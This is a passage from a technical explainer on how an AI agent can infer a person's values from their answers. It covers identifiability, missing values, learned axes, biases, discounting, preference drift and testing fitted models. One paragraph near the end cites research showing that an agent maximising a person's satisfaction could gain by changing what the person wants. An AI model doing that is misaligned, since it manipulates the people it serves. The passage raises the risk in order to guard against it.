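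Full rank isn't enough, because the dimensions may still move together almost perfectly. Suppose five questions have differences of (+1, −0.8) on fairness and loyalty, and the other five have (+0.8, −1). The rank is 2, but the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, is 9. The sum of the two weights is then roughly nine times as uncertain as their difference, and the agent would need about 81 times as many such answers to know the sum as precisely as it now knows the difference. Replacing one question of each kind with a question about fairness alone and one about loyalty alone lowers the condition number to about 3.5.

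Rank and condition number ignore how predictable the answers are, so the agent should also calculate the expected information gain. If (2, 0.5) and (5, 3.5) are equally likely, a question whose options differ only by one point of fairness gives just 0.05 bits, because the person would almost always choose the fairer option in either case. A question whose options differ only by one point of loyalty gives 0.16 bits, and the question about the place on the course gives 0.30. If the person says they would put the friend first in two such cases, the probability of (5, 3.5) rises from 50% to 91%.

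A recovery check tests the whole procedure on invented people whose weights are known. The designer uses the choice model to generate their answers to the planned questions, then fits weights to those answers and compares them with the true ones. With ten (+1, −1) questions, the estimated differences between the fairness and loyalty weights would follow the true differences, but the estimated sums would all stay at the prior mean. The check should use as many answers per person as real users will give, since a design that works with 500 may fail with 20. Passing shows only that the procedure works for people who answer as the choice model assumes.

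Sometimes no realistic question separates two dimensions. The agent can then merge them or report only the combination the answers determine, such as "you put fairness ahead of loyalty when the two are equally at stake."

### A value missing from the list

Suppose the person's true weights are 1 on fairness, 0.5 on loyalty and 1 on respect for the school's rules, but the agent's list leaves out the rules. In every question so far, the fairer option has also followed the rules better, by the same margin. Reporting the friend has an advantage of 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The agent attributes the effect of the rules to fairness and arrives at weights of 2 and 0.5, so it mistakes this person for the fairness-first candidate.

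Now a friend breaks a rule that is itself unfair. Reporting the friend scores −1 on fairness, −1 on loyalty and +1 on the rules. The person's true advantage for reporting is −0.5, so there is a 38% chance that they report the friend, but the agent calculates an advantage of −2.5 and predicts 8%.

When the missing value follows fairness less closely, fairness gets part of the credit:

estimated fairness weight ≈ true fairness weight + b × missing weight

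where b is the average change in the missing score for each extra point of fairness, with loyalty held fixed. If b were 0.5 here, the estimate would be about 1.5.

A missing value distorts the estimated weights even if it is unrelated to the listed values, because it acts like random error. For example, a person might have a weight of 2 on fairness, and a missing value might add 2 to the fairer option in half the questions and subtract 2 in the other half. They would choose the fairer option 98% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 74% overall, so the agent would estimate the fairness weight at about 1.05.

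*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) distinguishes this case, in which the true reward depends on features the learner can't see, from one in which the learner sees extra features that don't affect the reward. The learner can mistakenly give those extra features weight. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, if most of the better answers in a dataset are also polite, a reward model may give politeness more weight even for questions where it is irrelevant.

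The rank of the matrix can't reveal a missing value, because the matrix has no column for it. The agent can instead offer pairs of options that score the same on every listed dimension, such as telling a teacher in person or filing the official form that the rules require. The fitted function predicts a 50% chance for each option. If the person picks the rule-following option in five different pairs like this, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32, the list is probably missing a value. A scoring mistake could produce the same pattern, so the agent should ask the person why they chose as they did.

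### Learned axes and their names

Named scores fix what each weight refers to. Software that learns its dimensions from many people's choices has no such anchor, as the three candidates can show. Replace the fairness and loyalty scores with their sum and their difference (fairness minus loyalty). The new weights are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones:

| Candidate | Weights on fairness, loyalty | Weights on sum, difference |
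|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first | 2, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| Loyalty-first | 0.5, 2 | 1.25, −0.75 |
| Even | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 0 |

Each option has the same value for a given candidate under both descriptions, so no answer can show which description is right. But the candidates differ on both values when described on the old axes, and on only one when described on the new axes.

The same is true of any number of learned dimensions. Let V be the table that turns the numbers describing a text into scores, and w a person's weights on those scores. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w leaves the predictions unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues, who built Reward Basis Decomposition, point out that a suitable R can make a learned axis match a concept such as helpfulness as closely or as poorly as one likes. Accurate predictions therefore don't justify calling one of a model's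 axes "fairness".

They report only quantities that R can't change, such as the full direction of a person's preferences. When readable axes are needed, they suggest finding the directions along which people differ most, then applying varimax, a standard rotation that makes each axis depend strongly on a few entries and weakly on the rest. This ties the axes to differences between people rather than to the arbitrary basis the software reached.

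The names still need their own evidence. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts from the same prompts, then used each model's texts to get a direction for each concept. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, the similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.67 over six concepts, but was −0.25 for repetition. Directions from two halves of the same model's texts had a similarity of 0.85 or more, so chance doesn't explain the gap between models. A better way to test a name is to check whether it predicts which text in a new pair scores higher on the axis, as Movva and colleagues did for their features.

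### When more people do not help

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that asking more people can completely fail to settle such questions. In their model, each person has an ideal point, the option they would like best, and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. Everyone shares one metric, a rule for measuring how far apart two options are. The model suits questions in which more isn't always better, such as how severely a school should punish cheating.

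With a single dimension, the arithmetic is short. Put a warning at 0, a failed exam at 1 and expulsion at 2. The squared distance from a person's ideal point u to an option is m times the square of the ordinary distance, and everyone shares the unknown m. Comparing a warning with a failed exam gives a gap of

m u² − m (1 − u)² = m (2u − 1)

Suppose someone could state this gap exactly as 1. Then m could be 1 and the ideal point 1, or m could be 2 and the ideal point 0.75, and every other positive m also has an ideal point that fits. Adding a thousand people with one answer each would provide no information about m, because each person adds another unknown ideal point. A second answer from the same person does help, because the gap between a warning and expulsion would be 0 if m is 1 and −2 if m is 2.

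In d dimensions, each person adds d unknowns. If nobody gives more than d answers, and the options don't line up in some special way, every metric fits all the answers perfectly, even if infinitely many people state exact gaps. Canal and colleagues had shown earlier that somewhat more than d answers each are enough if there are many people. Twenty answers per person can therefore be enough with five dimensions, but not with the 4,096 dimensions that some language models use to represent a text.

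The exception is when the options fall into groups that each vary in only a few respects. If a group varies in r respects and enough people answer, r + 1 exact answers per person are enough to learn the part of the metric that applies to that group. The software can then combine the parts. Wang and colleagues tested this only on simulated people, using ten dimensions and 80 groups of options that each varied along a single line. Two yes-or-no answers per person were enough for good recovery, even with random errors, but recovery got worse when the options strayed far from their lines. An agent could copy this design by asking one set of people about cases that differ only in the severity of the penalty, and another set about cases that differ only in how close the friend is.

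The theorem applies to agents that try to learn from a crowd what counts as similar without knowing each person's ideal. It doesn't apply to a weighted sum with fixed scores, because the shared part is already known in that case.

### Which ambiguities matter

| What stays open | Harmless for | Harmful for |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point | Choosing from a fixed set of options | Judging whether any option is acceptable, comparing plans of different lengths |
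| Scale | Ranking options, predicting similar answers | Comparing people, weighing a value against an outside cost |
| Gaps between ordered outcomes | Choosing between certain outcomes | Choosing between risks |
| Weights on dimensions that move together | Cases where they still move together | Cases with a different trade, showing people their weights |
| Credit owed to a missing value | Cases where it follows the listed values as before | Cases where it comes apart from them |
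| Choice of learned axes | All predictions | Naming the axes, reading one person's weights |

A change in the world can move an agent from the middle column to the right-hand one. Suppose reporting leads to a warning 90% of the time and to expulsion 10% of the time, and the agent asks only about reporting. The answers might show that reporting has an average value of 1, compared with 0 for silence. Both outcomes could then have a value of 1, or a warning could be worth 2 and expulsion −8. If the school starts expelling half the students reported, reporting is still worth 1 with the first pair of values but −3 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data determine only averages over possible outcomes, and the chances of those outcomes then change, the learned function can assign almost any value to the affected actions.

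They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. However, most kinds of data they studied leave similar things open when they come from the same environment. In the case of the friend who cheated, the agent would therefore probably learn more by asking about schools with different penalties than by asking for both ratings and choices about a single school.

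## Separating values from mistakes and changes of mind

An agent that uses the logistic choice model assumes that people tend to choose what they value and depart from it only at random. But many mistakes are systematic. A student who dreads confrontation will keep quiet whenever a friend cheats, and the agent will mistake this for loyalty.

### Values and how people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person values, like the personal value function here. The planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including reasoning, habits, fears and biases. An agent can observe only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

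Suppose a student always sides with friends. Each row below combines a reward function with a planner, and every combination produces this behaviour:

| What the student values | How the student chooses | What an agent should do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty more than fairness | Picks the better option | Stay silent |
| Fairness more than loyalty | Gives in to a fear of confrontation | Report |
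| Nothing | Sides with friends out of habit | Either |
| Doing exactly what they in fact do | Picks the better option | Stay silent |
| Doing anything except what they in fact do | Picks the worse option | Report |

The last two rows describe a perfectly rational student and a perfectly anti-rational one, and they behave identically.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. They assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Asking a different kind of question can resolve some of the ambiguities that remain when answers are perfectly consistent, but not this one. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the agent does, the person could have values for which the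 agent's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

More observation helps a little. If the student uses an anonymous form to report friends, loyalty was probably not what kept them silent. But the agent still can't tell whether the student has a fear of confrontation they would like to be rid of, or values keeping the peace, which is missing from the agent's list. An agent acting for the student should report the friend openly if the cause is fear, but may do better to stay silent if it is a value.

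### Why the simplest explanation fails

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour and takes very little extra code, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The pairs in the bottom three rows of the table come close to that minimum, because each consists of the behaviour program plus a line or two, such as an instruction to value whatever that program does.

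A pair that people would find reasonable needs more code, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include such details. It would also have to choose between judgments on which people differ. For example, Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

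A preference for simplicity would therefore favour one of the bottom three rows over the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label it a conjecture.

Their point about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture. Someone with weights of −0.5 on fairness and −2 on loyalty who tends to choose the option they value less gives every answer with the same probability as the loyalty-first candidate. In the logistic choice model, this person has a temperature of −1. The two descriptions differ only in their minus signs, so they are nearly the same length.

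People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they can't have learned from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. An agent that fits positive weights on named dimensions with the logistic choice model already makes several, including that people care about the listed dimensions and tend to choose what is better by their own standards. These assumptions exclude the bottom three rows of the table, but also the student who is afraid of confrontation.

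### Where better assumptions could come from

Psychologists have catalogued many human errors, which a designer can build into the planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people, including in a driving task. A learner that assumed only random errors did badly at inferring the goals of a short-sighted simulated person. In many cases, assuming the right type of error led to much better inferences than assuming random errors, even when the learner had the size of the error wrong.

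This approach assumes that psychologists have identified the error, that this person makes it, and that it is in fact an error. For example, research could show that students overestimate how angry a friend will be about being reported. The agent could then correct for that false expectation, but the research wouldn't show how much a student ought to mind a friend's anger.

Another approach is to measure a person's errors on tasks where the goal is known. Suppose the student plays a game that awards points for reporting a partner who breaks the rules. The points give reporting an advantage of 1.5, but the student reports only 18% of the time, as if reporting had an advantage of −1.5. The agent concludes that fear lowers the advantage of reporting by 3. If the student also reports real friends 18% of the time, the agent adds 3 to the apparent advantage of −1.5 and gets 1.5, the same as for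 the fairness-first candidate.

The calculation assumes that the student cares only about points in the game, and that the fear is equally strong with a partner and a friend. If the student stayed silent because they liked the partner, the agent would mistake a real value for an error and remove it. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward function in two separate steps, and concluded that the approach has significant practical challenges, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

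The agent can also look at how the person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards almost certainly beat his, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him with a big win and be judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and nobody can read a person's thoughts this way.

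Behaviour can't show whether the student wants a motive to count as one of their values, so the practical option is to ask them. The agent might ask, "You seem to stay silent mainly to avoid an argument. Should I take that into account when I act for you?" If the student says no, the agent removes the effect of confrontation from its estimate of their values, and if they say yes, it adds a dimension for keeping the peace.

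Asking people which of their answers were mistakes assumes that they can judge their own rationality and will judge it the same way tomorrow. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people tend to overlook their own biases and to assess their own values differently depending on question order. An agent should therefore ask about one specific pattern, with real examples from the person's answers, and ask again before it relies on the reply for something important.

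### How small an error can mislead

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between a learned reward function and the true one. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank all possible plans in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

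They prove that for the usual models of behaviour, no error is small enough to be safe in every case. The problem is easiest to see when a person has almost no preference. If an option has an advantage of 0.02, the person chooses it 50.5% of the time, and if it has a disadvantage of 0.02, 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the assumed behaviour is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. The same error does little harm when preferences are clearer. For someone who reports a friend 82% of the time, it changes the inferred advantage of reporting from 1.5 to about 1.43.

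Errors about how much a person discounts the future can do more damage. Suppose that reporting a friend leads to a quarrel now, valued at -90, and to a better friendship next year, valued at 100. A student who counts next year's benefits at 90% of their value is indifferent. If the agent assumes 91%, reporting has an advantage of 1, so the agent can explain the student's indifference only by changing its estimate of the quarrel or the friendship. If both amounts were ten times larger, the discrepancy would be 10. Since the theorem puts no limit on such amounts, any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a learned function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about the consequences of the person's actions.

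A mistake about which options the person had can also be very harmful, as Freedman and colleagues showed in work that Skalse and Abate cite. If the student didn't know about the anonymous form, their failure to use it isn't evidence about their loyalty. By contrast, a wrong temperature doesn't change the ranking of plans, because it only changes the scale of the learned function.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude more hopefully that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward function fits the data best, rarely holds in practice, and that another is a technical condition Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. They also object to how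 Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions, because two functions can be numerically close and still rank plans in opposite orders.

An agent with a short list of dimensions is probably closer to the hopeful case. Its scores are fixed, its prior rules out enormous weights, and the regression described earlier has a single best fit. If neither the quarrel nor the friendship could be worth more than 5, assuming 91% instead of 90% would change the advantage by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may weaken their results, but warn that the restricted set must still include the true one. Small random inaccuracies are therefore tolerable here, but a fear worth 3 points is too large for theorems about small errors to cover.

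### Impatience

Most learners assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each period of delay. Much evidence suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t periods away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k measures impatience. The discounted value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, so people can change their minds just because time passes.

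Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 in the next period, and the benefit in the period after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is at the gym, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. Exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting that never leads to such reversals.

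Another naive person enjoys owning a membership (+1), dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it later. For this person too, buying has an advantage of 1 and exercising a disadvantage of 1, so both people have a 73% chance of buying and a 27% chance of exercising. But if they gave future benefits their full value, the first would gain 14 by exercising and the second would lose 1. An agent should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell them apart from their behaviour.

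Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a fixed end, even if the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts. The learner can still predict what the impatient person will do, but not what they would do if they were patient. For the student who resolves every evening to report a friend the next day, the agent has to ask the student whether they regret not having reported the friend.

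### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's moral choices stay the same over a short time. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session with the layout rearranged.

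In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analysed went against their own usual answer 1% of the time or less on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion. Only five of the 52 never reversed an answer. In the smaller study, 19 people went against their usual answer about 10% of the time on the one pair that clearly divided opinion.

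People do not seem to reverse their usual answers out of haste. On one of the divisive pairs, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Reversals were more common when the person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. This is a problem for an agent that chooses its questions carefully, because these close calls reveal the most about a person's weights but get less consistent answers.

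Reversals at this rate don't prove that anyone's values changed. Under the logistic choice model, a person whose weights never change and who gives one patient an advantage of 1.8 will still choose the other 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that someone who is indifferent can alternate between two patients while following a stable rule.

They looked for changes in the weights by fitting a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, only about 6 points less. That gap probably understates how much people differ, because the models of different people used all their sessions, and models fitted to more data are less erratic. A better benchmark is a simulated person who always follows the same rule, whose session models agreed 88.6% of the time.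 Of the roughly 20 points of disagreement between a real person's sessions, limited data therefore accounts for about 11, and the person's inconsistency accounts for the other 9.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

*Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study by several of the same researchers, analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. The reversal rate was 6% to 20%, depending on the pair of patients. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), which is direct but weak evidence of drift.

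The researchers split people at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how stable their session models were:

| Answers | Session models | People | What the researchers saw over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, starting from more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, little change |
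| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large shifts in the importance of features |

The shifts in the last group are hard to interpret. The measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only rise, even if someone's weights move back and forth at random. Better evidence of real change is that, in three of four tests, predictions for this group got worse as time passed after training. A model trained on each person's own answers was also wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. Some of that gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random answers.

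An agent can distinguish drift from noise by the order of the answers. Take the three candidates, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the person changes their mind between two weeks, after which they are equally likely to be any of the three. The agent asks about cases like the friend who cheated in both weeks:

| Week one | Week two | Likelihood of the answers if the person changed, relative to fixed weights | Probability of a change |
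|---|---|---|---|
| One "report", one "stay silent" | One of each | 0.94 | 9% |
| Two "report" | Two "stay silent" | 2.8 | 24% |
| Four "report" | Four "stay silent" | 18 | 66% |

The first two rows contain the same number of each answer, but only the second suggests a change. If the weights are fixed, all the answers count equally and the agent predicts a 50% chance of another report. If the person has changed, only the second week counts and the agent predicts a 29% chance. Averaging these predictions, weighted by the probability of each case, gives 45% in the second row. When weights can take any value, the agent can slightly widen its uncertainty about each one between sessions so that recent answers have more influence.

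The agent can't tell from the order of the answers whether a person's values changed or a bad mood lasted all day. To help separate the two, it can repeat some questions within a session and others between sessions. Reversals within a session are mostly noise. If answers reverse more often between sessions, the extra reversals come from drift or passing moods. Differences that disappear in a third session were probably due to mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* repeated questions both within and between sessions, but combined the results into one stability score.

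### When reflection changes the answer

Even when a change lasts, the agent may not be right to follow it. Many people in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an agent should follow the change if people were forming a settled view, and may be right to ignore it if they were tired. The researchers couldn't tell which had happened because they recorded people's choices but not the reasons for each change. Giving recent answers more weight suits a real change of mind, while fatigue calls for methods that tolerate noisy answers. Using the wrong approach makes the estimate worse.

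When a person's two answers conflict, the agent should show them both and ask what changed. If a student now wants to report a friend because they have realised that another student lost a scholarship, the new answer should replace the old one. The student gave the old answer without understanding the situation, so it is useful only for predicting what they do when they overlook such things. If the student says they were tired or had just quarrelled with the friend when they gave one of the answers, the agent should give that answer little weight, whether it came first or last. If the student can't explain the change, the agent should keep both answers and ask again on another day.

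Sometimes the student will remain divided. The agent should then report the conflict and leave the decision to them, especially if the action is hard to undo. Averaging the answers could produce weights that the student would reject on either day. The agent should take the same care when the student is indifferent, because the choice still matters to others. Boerstler and colleagues note that patients care who gets a kidney even when the person choosing has no preference.

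The agent also needs a rule for changes it caused. Armstrong and Mindermann show how an agent that maximises a person's expected satisfaction could gain by altering what the person wants. Even if the agent thinks the altered wants are very unlikely to be the person's real values, the change can look worthwhile if those wants are easy enough to satisfy. An agent can avoid this incentive by judging its influence by the values the person had beforehand, and by accepting a change only if the person later endorses it without prompting and knowing the reasons against it.

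## Testing the fitted function

Weights that fit a person's past answers may still predict new ones badly, so an evaluator should test them before the agent acts on them. The evaluator starts with the easiest test, which is to predict answers the agent did not use to fit the weights. Later tests show whether the personal weights contributed to the result, whether the predicted probabilities are right, how much better any function could do, and whether the weights also work in other kinds of cases. The person sees the weights last, because seeing them could change the answers that the other tests need.

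### Predicting held-out answers

The evaluator sets aside some of the person's answers before the agent fits the weights, then counts how many of those answers the function predicts correctly. The held-out questions should be a random sample of the cases the agent will meet. Questions chosen for their information gain are often close calls, so accuracy on them would understate accuracy in everyday cases. If the agent asked the same question twice in different words, the evaluator should set aside both answers or neither.

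If the function predicts a share p of n answers correctly, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For ten held-out answers it gives:

| Correct out of ten | 95% interval for true accuracy | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31% to 83% | 38% |
| 7 | 40% to 89% | 17% |
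| 8 | 49% to 94% | 5% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% | 0.1% |

With ten answers, a function must predict at least nine correctly to rule out guessing, but that standard is too strict. If the person is the fairness-first candidate and every question is like the one about the friend who cheated, even the true weights predict each answer with 82% accuracy and get nine or more right only 43% of the time. Ten answers can't show that a function is good, but they can show that it is very bad, since only three correct predictions would rule out a true accuracy much above 60%.

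An agent with only twenty answers can fit the weights to nineteen, predict the one left out, and repeat this until it has predicted every answer once. If sixteen predictions are correct, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 58% to 92%. With 80 correct predictions on 100 held-out answers, the interval is 71% to 87%. A developer who tests the method on 100 people, with ten held-out answers each, can estimate its average accuracy to within about three percentage points, but still won't know which of those people it works badly for.

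### Comparison with other people's weights

A function may predict well only because most people would have given the same answers. The evaluator should therefore also predict the held-out answers with the group's average weights and with the weights of another person picked at random. The personal weights pass this test if they predict better than both. If the group average does equally well, the agent has no reason yet to prefer the personal weights. If the other person's weights do equally well, the personal differences are probably noise.

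Comparing probabilities reveals more than counting correct predictions. In the earlier group, 80% of students are loyalty-first, and an agent that knows only the group's shares gives every student a 28% chance of reporting a friend. If a fairness-first student reports the friend in eight of ten held-out cases, the student's true weights make those answers about 360 times as probable as the group's shares do. If a loyalty-first student stays silent in eight of ten cases, the true weights make the answers only 1.2 times as probable. Ten answers can therefore be enough to show that personal weights improve predictions for an unusual person, but far too few to show it for a typical one.

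When personal weights show no advantage, the evaluator should check that the test could have detected one. Eldagla and colleagues did this by planting known preferences.

### Comparison with a flexible model

Neither comparison shows whether the list of dimensions is complete. A better check is a model that learns its own patterns, because it may predict answers that the listed dimensions can't explain.

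Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, made this comparison with 15,226,477 judgments from the Moral Machine. In each dilemma, an empty driverless car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model had 22 parameters. Twenty were weights for kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and the model added up the weights of the characters in each group. The other two were penalties, one for a group the car had to swerve to save and one for a group that was crossing illegally. The logistic choice model turned the difference between the two totals into a probability.

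The competing model was a neural network with over 3,000 parameters. It received the same information but could combine it in any way. The researchers trained both models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest.

With small samples, the network predicted badly and the simple model did better. More data barely changed the simple model's accuracy, and the network overtook it as the data grew. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used 12.5 million judgments and put the crossover at roughly 100,000.

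On the full data, the network led the simple model by only 1.2 percentage points, but the simple model was badly wrong about some dilemmas. In one from the earlier paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%. The simple model predicted 41% because its two penalties together outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat.

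Agrawal and colleagues looked for missing features where the simple model disagreed most with the network, a method they call scientific regret minimization. They didn't look where the model disagreed most with people's answers, because the largest of those gaps often come from errors in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently sacrificed four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% had sacrificed the humans. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma, so comparing the model with the network didn't lead the researchers to add a feature that would explain a mistake.

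The comparison suggested that people apply an extra rule when humans are up against animals, and another when the old are up against the young. The researchers added these and four similar contrasts, then repeated the process three times:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 parameters) | 75.6% |
| Adding six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
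| Adding finer contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matched the network's accuracy, and people can still interpret its weights. Because a search like this can pick up chance patterns in the data, the researchers tested three of the effects in new experiments. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online.

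In the first, people chose between a human and a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, in all 18 comparisons. In the second, people held a child's illegal crossing against a group more when an adult was with the child than when the child was alone, and three of the four predicted differences were significant. In the third, the crossing had no signal, so nobody could tell who was in the wrong. People were less inclined to save men and large people, and when the car was heading for one of them, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt, and all four predicted differences appeared.

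This method needs data from many people because single answers are noisy. Suppose the true chance of an answer is 80% and a model puts it at 70%. The model's squared error is 0.01, but the squared difference between a single yes-or-no answer and the true chance averages 0.16, sixteen times as much. A network can reveal the model's error only after learning from a great many similar answers, more than any one person gives. A developer can use the group's answers to find missing dimensions, then fit each person's weights on the longer list. A concern that only one person has will not show up this way, so the agent has to ask about it.

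A weighted sum therefore passes this test only if it matches a flexible model trained on enough data. With fewer than 100,000 judgments, the 22-parameter model would have predicted better than the flexible one, despite being wrong about the woman and the cat. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) likewise found that, in simulated populations, neural networks outperformed a hierarchical model whose assumptions were wrong. For a single person, a practical flexible model is a language model that has seen the person's earlier answers. If it predicts clearly better than the weighted sum, the developer should look at the cases where the two differ most. On ten held-out answers, however, even if the two disagreed on five and the language model was right each time, that result would have a 3% probability by chance.

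### Calibration

An agent that compares the risk of acting with the burden of asking another question needs reliable probabilities. A function is well calibrated if the events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Agrawal and colleagues checked their network's calibration separately, because many modern networks rank cases well but give poor probabilities.

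Suppose a function gives its predicted option an 82% chance on five held-out questions and a 62% chance on five others. If it is well calibrated, it should get about 7.2 right on average, and anything from five to nine is within normal variation. Ten answers are therefore enough to detect only gross overconfidence. Checking the 80% predictions to within five percentage points takes about 250 answers, which usually means combining answers from many people.

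If events with a predicted chance of 95% happen only 75% of the time, the function fails the calibration test. If it is consistently overconfident, the developer can shrink all the weights by the same factor without changing how the function ranks options. A function can pass the test and still be useless for telling people apart. For example, if 28% of the students in a group would report a friend, a function that gave every student a 28% chance would be perfectly calibrated for the group.

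### The limit set by the person's own consistency

An accuracy of 76% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistently the person answers. Agrawal and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 80.4% by predicting the majority's choice on each dilemma. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the majorities were computed from the same answers being predicted. It also applies only to models that treat everyone alike, and a model with personal weights could exceed it by predicting who will disagree with the majority.

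An evaluator can estimate one person's ceiling by repeating questions. If the person gives their usual answer with probability q, no function can predict that question with an accuracy above q. Two separate answers agree with probability r = q² + (1 − q)², so

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The fairness-first candidate, who reports a friend 82% of the time, gives the same answer both times only 70% of the time when asked twice. An evaluator who mistook 70% for the highest possible accuracy would wrongly suspect an error if a function predicted 80% of the answers correctly.

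When some questions are harder than others, the ceiling lies between the average agreement and the value from the formula. For example, if the average agreement is 75%, the ceiling is between 75% and 85%. The kidney study measured q directly. On the pairs that divided opinion, people gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time, so that is roughly the ceiling for those pairs. People may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

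If eight of ten repeated answers agree, the interval for r is 49% to 94%, and the ceiling could be anywhere from about 50% to 97%. The estimate becomes useful when the evaluator pools repeated answers from many people. If the group average predicts 70% of answers, personal weights predict 76%, and the ceiling is 80%, then personal weights provide six of the ten percentage points available above the group average. A function whose accuracy is close to the ceiling has passed, and more questions of the same kind would add little. If its accuracy is far below the ceiling, the function is missing a predictable pattern in the answers. Accuracy well above the ceiling usually means that test answers have leaked into the training data.

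### Transfer to a different kind of case

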